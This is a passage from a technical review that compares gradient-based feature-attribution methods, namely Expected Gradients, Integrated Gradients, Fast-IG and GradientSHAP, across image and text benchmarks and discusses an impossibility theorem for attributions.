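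EG is still used to explain finished models. *Predicting Therapeutic Outcome via Aligning Patient-Specific Knowledge Graph and Gene-Level Perturbation Representations* (2026), for example, also predicts how patients respond to drugs, but it applies EG to a trained network to find the genes behind the predictions, whereas Erion and colleagues used EG to build knowledge about genes into training.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that attributions are often too unreliable to train on, because a gradient can change sharply between two inputs that look the same. Its method searches a small region around each training example for the largest gradient of the irrelevant features, and penalises that gradient. The paper reports 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and the method worked even when only 20% of the training examples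 had annotations. EG also uses gradients away from the input, but it averages them along lines to other examples, so a sharp change close to the input may barely affect the attribution.

Better attributions may not mean that the model has changed in the intended way. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which uses the same kind of penalised loss, cautions that an overlap between attributions and the features a person marked doesn't prove that the model relies on those features.

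Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this directly. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, that gave away the correct label in most of the training images. They tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random. Penalising attributions outside the clothes, or matching the attributions to their outline, raised the share of attribution on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and requires no attributions.

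Dembinsky and colleagues used plain gradients for the penalties because an earlier comparison had found that these worked best for penalties of this kind, though the differences between attribution methods were small. EG or Fast-IG might still do better.

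## What benchmark comparisons show

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so most benchmarks test whether a method ranks features in the right order. They do this by hiding features according to their attributions and recording how the model's output changes. These benchmarks give conflicting results on how EG and Fast-IG compare with IG, partly because some of them ran Fast-IG on networks for which its formula is wrong.

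### Insertion, deletion and other masking metrics

The deletion test overwrites an image's pixels, starting with the most important, for example with grey or with a blurred copy of the image. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank or blurred image, also starting with the most important. The scores in earlier sections are the areas under the curve of the model's output in each test. High insertion scores and low deletion scores are better.

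Suppose an image has four pixels that add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the model's output, and the blank image has an output of 0. With the number of pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the areas are:

| Order | Output as pixels are added | Insertion | Output as pixels are removed | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 6.25 | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 3.75 |
| Random, on average | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 5 | 10, 7.5, 5, 2.5, 0 | 5 |
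| Least important first | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 | 3.75 | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 6.25 |

If the insertion and deletion tests overwrite pixels in the same way, ranking pixels at random gives equal scores on average for any model. This is because adding a random tenth of the pixels to a blank image and removing a random nine tenths from the full image both leave a random tenth visible. A ranking with nearly equal scores therefore contains little information. Yang and colleagues introduced the DiffID metric, the difference between the two scores, in 2023.

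Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels in their 2022 deletion tests to limit the effect of unrealistic images on the scores. The "remove and retrain" test instead trains a new model on masked images so that it learns to ignore the overwritten pixels. Gevaert and colleagues object that the new model can rely on different parts of the image, so the test no longer measures what the original model used.

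Some researchers respond by trusting insertion more than deletion. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) treats insertion as the main score because removing pixels can create unnatural images to which networks react unpredictably. But insertion tests also use unnatural images, so this is not a reason to prefer them. Adding the top tenth of the pixels to a blank image produces the same picture as removing the other nine tenths from the full image.

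The choice of replacement pixels also matters. Gevaert and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores changed greatly depending on whether masked pixels became zeros or random noise. In their own experiments on eight datasets, different metrics seemed to measure different properties, and results on one dataset didn't necessarily carry over to another.

### Expected Gradients on 18 related metrics

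Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG on synthetic data with correlated features, using 900 examples for training and 100 for testing. Their 18 metrics combine three choices:

- The test either keeps the most important features or removes them.
- It ranks features by positive attributions, negative attributions or absolute size.
- It replaces masked features with their mean, with values resampled from the data, or with values imputed from the features that are still visible.

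They oriented every metric so that higher is better:

| Ranked by | Replacement | Keep, EG | Keep, IG | Remove, EG | Remove, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 3.612 | 3.539 |
| Positive | Resampled | 3.800 | 3.736 | 3.575 | 3.503 |
| Positive | Imputed | 3.973 | 3.920 | 3.525 | 3.365 |
| Negative | Mean | 3.615 | 3.543 | 3.759 | 3.687 |
| Negative | Resampled | 3.551 | 3.476 | 3.830 | 3.754 |
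| Negative | Imputed | 3.873 | 3.808 | 3.683 | 3.543 |
| Absolute | Mean | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.872 |
| Absolute | Resampled | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.859 |
| Absolute | Imputed | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.822 |

EG scored best on 17 of the 18 metrics, but mostly by small margins. On the positive and negative metrics, its lead was between 1% and 5%. EG and IG were close together on these metrics and far ahead of plain gradients and a random order, which both scored about zero. A plain gradient shows whether raising a feature would raise the output, but not whether the feature's current value has already raised it. Plain gradients did much better on the metrics that use only the size of the attributions, scoring from 0.616 to 0.887.

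Erion and colleagues report p = 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ for EG's 17 wins on 18 metrics. This is the probability of at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin (19/2¹⁸). The calculation treats the metrics as independent, but they come from the same data, and many differ only in how they replace a masked feature. If EG happened to rank the features slightly better on these 100 test examples, it would probably win on most of the metrics.

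If the three replacement methods count as a single test decided by majority, the 18 metrics reduce to six tests. EG wins all six, which has a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016, by chance. If the 18 metrics amount to only three independent tests, that probability is 1/8. The table doesn't show how many independent tests there are, so nobody can correct the p-value from it. Repeating the comparison on new datasets and newly trained models would be better evidence.

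The metrics also handle missing features much as EG does. In a linear model, replacing a feature with its mean changes the output by exactly its EG attribution, while IG from any baseline other than the mean measures a different change. This similarity can't fully explain EG's results, because its largest leads come from removing features and imputing their values. Imputation uses the visible features, whereas EG draws its baselines independently of the input. But all three replacement methods are based on the data rather than a fixed reference, which may still favour EG.

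### Fast-IG and IG on AlexNet

In 2021, Hesse and colleagues adapted four of these metrics to images and used them on an ordinary AlexNet and one without bias terms. They replaced masked pixels with pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the image.

The keep-positive score masks every pixel with a negative attribution, then masks the remaining pixels from least to most positive. It measures the area under the curve of the correct class's logit, and higher is better. The keep-negative score does the same for negative attributions, so lower is better. The two absolute scores rank pixels by the size of their attributions and measure accuracy instead of the logit.

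| Network | Method and gradient evaluations | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower) | Keep absolute (higher) | Remove absolute (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | IG, 128 | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| Ordinary | EG, 1 | 4.92 | 2.97 | 20.49 | 13.76 |
| Ordinary | Plain gradient, 1 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 20.78 | 11.82 |
| Ordinary | Random order | 3.68 | 3.68 | 14.12 | 14.10 |
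| Bias-free | IG, 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Bias-free | Fast-IG, 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Bias-free | EG, 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Bias-free | Plain gradient, 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Bias-free | Random order | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

On the bias-free network, Fast-IG and IG have practically the same scores because their attributions are the same there, so the match is not evidence that those attributions are good. The comparison with other one-gradient methods is more informative. Fast-IG beat one-draw EG on all four metrics and the plain gradient on three. The plain gradient did better on the fourth, which measures the effect of removing important pixels.

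Scores from the two networks can't be compared directly, because the keep-positive score is measured in logits, which can be larger in one network than in the other. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer would double every logit, and with it the score, without changing the predicted classes or the ranking of the pixels. IG's 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet and Fast-IG's 7.38 on the bias-free one therefore don't show that removing the biases made the explanations worse.

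The two absolute scores don't have this problem because they measure accuracy. But they depend on how well each network recognises partly blurred images. Even a random order keeps more accuracy on the ordinary network, at 14.12 against 13.52, so methods can only be compared fairly on the same network.

The table includes EG only with a single draw, so the results don't show whether EG with 128 draws would match IG. It also omits Input×Gradient on the ordinary AlexNet, which is what someone gets by running the Fast-IG code without retraining the network.

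### Fast-IG on ordinary networks

Zhu and colleagues compared many attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues introduced AttEXplore, which collects gradients along the path of an adversarial attack, a series of small changes that make the model misclassify the image. In December of that year, Zhu and colleagues tested an extended version, AttEXplore++, on five models. The table gives insertion scores followed by deletion scores:

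| Model | Paper | IG | Fast-IG | EG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | AttEXplore | 0.227 / 0.028 | 0.146 / 0.034 | 0.236 / 0.166 |
| Inception-v3 | AttEXplore++ | 0.227 / 0.027 | 0.143 / 0.032 | 0.304 / 0.301 |
| ResNet-50 | AttEXplore | 0.114 / 0.025 | 0.089 / 0.032 | 0.256 / 0.218 |
| ResNet-50 | AttEXplore++ | 0.112 / 0.023 | 0.088 / 0.030 | 0.324 / 0.300 |
| VGG16 | AttEXplore | 0.070 / 0.017 | 0.062 / 0.021 | 0.196 / 0.180 |
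| VGG16 | AttEXplore++ | 0.069 / 0.016 | 0.061 / 0.020 | 0.195 / 0.179 |
| MaxViT-T | AttEXplore++ | 0.530 / 0.172 | 0.434 / 0.171 | 0.524 / 0.457 |
| ViT-B/16 | Both | 0.346 / 0.051 | 0.216 / 0.071 | 0.361 / 0.329 |

In the AttEXplore++ tests, Fast-IG's insertion score was 11% to 38% below IG's. Its deletion score was also worse on every model except MaxViT-T, where the two methods tied.

But the Fast-IG column is almost certainly a test of Input×Gradient, because the models don't meet the conditions Fast-IG requires. In the instructions for their code, Zhu and colleagues direct users to pretrained models from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. Those networks have biases or batch normalisation, and the experimental settings in the two papers don't mention retraining without them. The last two models are also transformers.

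Zhu and colleagues also left Fast-IG and EG out of their speed comparison because they found the two methods' attributions less accurate. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how fast Fast-IG is, although speed is the main reason to use it.

More recent results agree that Input×Gradient does worse than IG on ordinary networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, the 2026 paper that also compared baselines for IG, tested both methods on three datasets and three pretrained classifiers. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used 200 steps for IG, which won on insertion, deletion and DiffID in all nine combinations. These are the DiffID scores, where higher is better:

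| Dataset | Network | Input×Gradient | IG | Input×Gradient as a share of IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | ResNet18 | 0.238 | 0.379 | 63% |
| Pet breeds | VGG16 | 0.406 | 0.526 | 77% |
| Pet breeds | InceptionV3 | 0.226 | 0.344 | 66% |
| Flowers | ResNet18 | 0.122 | 0.177 | 69% |
| Flowers | VGG16 | 0.278 | 0.318 | 88% |
| Flowers | InceptionV3 | 0.200 | 0.255 | 78% |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 0.104 | 0.159 | 65% |
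| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.188 | 0.240 | 78% |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 0.138 | 0.192 | 72% |

Input×Gradient, which uses one gradient, therefore scores roughly two thirds to nine tenths as high as IG with 200 gradients. That may be enough for a quick look at which parts of an image matter. These metrics use only the order of the pixels, so the scores don't mean that Input×Gradient approximates IG's values.

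The choice of path also made a big difference. On ImageNet with ResNet18, the paper's own method scored 0.342, more than twice IG's score. It also uses 200 steps, but it introduces the main shapes of the image before the fine detail. A user who can compute 200 gradients and cares only about masking scores would therefore do better with a different path than with plain IG.

### Expected Gradients scores that look random

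EG's results in the AttEXplore++ table are strange. On Inception-v3, EG scores 0.304 for insertion and 0.301 for deletion, almost exactly what a random order would produce. On the other four models, the gap between the two scores is somewhat larger but still less than a third of IG's.

EG beats IG on insertion for four of the five models but does far worse on deletion for all five. Zhu and colleagues treat insertion as the more important score, which hides EG's poor deletion scores. If EG's pixel ranking is close to random here, a random ranking would also beat IG on insertion, by a wide margin on VGG16. The pixels IG ranks highest may disrupt the network more than randomly chosen ones do, which would lower both of IG's scores. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score avoids much of this confusion, and by that measure IG comes first, Fast-IG second and EG last on all five models.

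Too few draws could explain part of EG's poor result, but the experimental settings in the two papers don't give the number of draws. Yang and colleagues used only 20 draws in 2023, and EG's DiffID on VGG-16 was still higher than IG's, at 0.263 against 0.203. In the AttEXplore++ table, EG scores 0.016 and IG 0.053. Even with a single draw, EG was well above a random order on three of Hesse and colleagues' four metrics. So an error in the code or an unusual set of baselines is also possible.

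The two papers by Zhu and colleagues also report different scores for the same methods. On Inception-v3, EG's deletion score rose from 0.166 in the first paper to 0.301 in the second, and the plain gradient's insertion score fell from 0.397 to 0.198, while IG's scores hardly changed. A different selection of images would have changed IG's scores too, so some of the other scores must have been calculated differently. EG's scores are weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

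The first paper also reports infidelity, which measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the input changes, so lower is better. On Inception-v3, IG scored 66.5, while Fast-IG and EG both scored about 111. The ranking was the same on ResNet-50 and VGG16. Unlike insertion and deletion, infidelity depends on the size of the attributions, not just their order, so a method can score badly only because its values are too large.

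Benchmark comparisons of EG and IG are mixed. EG did better in Yang and colleagues' tests, IG did much better in the AttEXplore papers, and Murphy and Shrestha's 2026 tests were narrowly split between the two. The question a user wants to answer should therefore matter more than any of these rankings in choosing between the methods.

### GradientSHAP on text

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on BERTAgent, a language model that measures how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). Their paper, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, used tweets, film reviews and women's accounts of verbal abuse.

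Their two main metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are the text versions of deletion and insertion. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes after removing the words with the largest attributions, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much the output changes after keeping only those words, so lower is better.

GradientSHAP, Captum's version of EG, was consistently among the two worst methods on both metrics, along with DeepLIFT. It was also fast:

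| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| Sequential IG, which treats each word separately | 4.6552 |
| IG, 300 steps | 0.4542 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.0467 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0456 |

Aghababaei and colleagues ran GradientSHAP with its reference implementation. If they kept Captum's default of five draws, the test compared 5 gradients with 300, which could explain the speed and the poor scores. The result is weak evidence against EG itself, though it is a good reason to avoid the default settings.

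Aghababaei and colleagues used 300 steps for IG because the completeness error kept falling up to about that number. But they found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency hardly changed between 50 steps and 1,000, so IG didn't need 300 steps for these metrics. If the time is proportional to the number of steps, 50-step IG would take about 0.08 seconds per text, less than twice as long as GradientSHAP.

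A small completeness error didn't guarantee good comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Of the four baselines tested with IG, mask tokens, which stand for hidden words, gave the smallest completeness error but the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It is worth checking both kinds of metric, because completeness error measures whether the sum has converged to the integral, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure whether the ranking predicts the effect of removing words.

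### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these predictions can be no better than random guessing if the attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity and the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks are rich enough, and the theorem covers both IG and SHAP. It applies to describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding features the model shouldn't rely on, and advising people on how to get a different decision.

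A model with one feature shows why. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and these two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both functions output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −2, so the attribution alone doesn't show whether raising x would raise or lower the output. The same can happen with many features if a model adds up a separate function of each, because one can bend any of these functions near the input without changing the attributions.

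EG has the same weakness. For a one-feature model, its attribution is the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. The function can change shape near the input without changing either number. EG estimates from a few draws don't satisfy completeness exactly, so the theorem no longer applies to them directly, but sampling error doesn't make the attributions more informative.

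Fast-IG is a partial exception. On a bias-free ReLU network, its attribution is the feature's value times the gradient at the input, so dividing by a nonzero value gives the gradient. In the small network from the section on Fast-IG, the attributions at (3, 1) were −3 and 4. Dividing by 3 and 1 gives slopes of −1 and 4, which correctly predict the effect of a small change. After a bias was added to the second unit, the slopes were still −1 and 4, but IG gave 0 and 3, and its zero for x₁ would wrongly suggest that changing x₁ has no effect.

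The theorem's requirement of a rich model class therefore rules out this simple failure for bias-free networks with a zero baseline. But the exception covers only small changes to the input. A slightly larger change can switch a unit on or off and reverse a feature's effect, which the gradient at the input does not reveal.

A defender of IG can reply that its attributions were never meant to predict such changes. They divide up the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, and in the example an attribution of 1 is correct for both functions. This is a good defence of the method, but people often do use attributions to predict such changes. A loan applicant who sees a negative attribution for income will naturally assume that a higher income would help.

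Another reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave better than g does. The masking benchmarks support this to some extent. On the ordinary AlexNet, IG's keep-positive score was 7.57, against 3.68 for a random order, so its attributions helped predict what happens when large parts of an image disappear. This doesn't show they predict the effect of changing one applicant's income.

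Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly, since repeated model evaluations can outperform many attribution methods. For example, to find out whether a higher income would change a loan decision, a bank can raise the income in the application and run the model again. This takes one forward pass, which is less computation than even Fast-IG needs.
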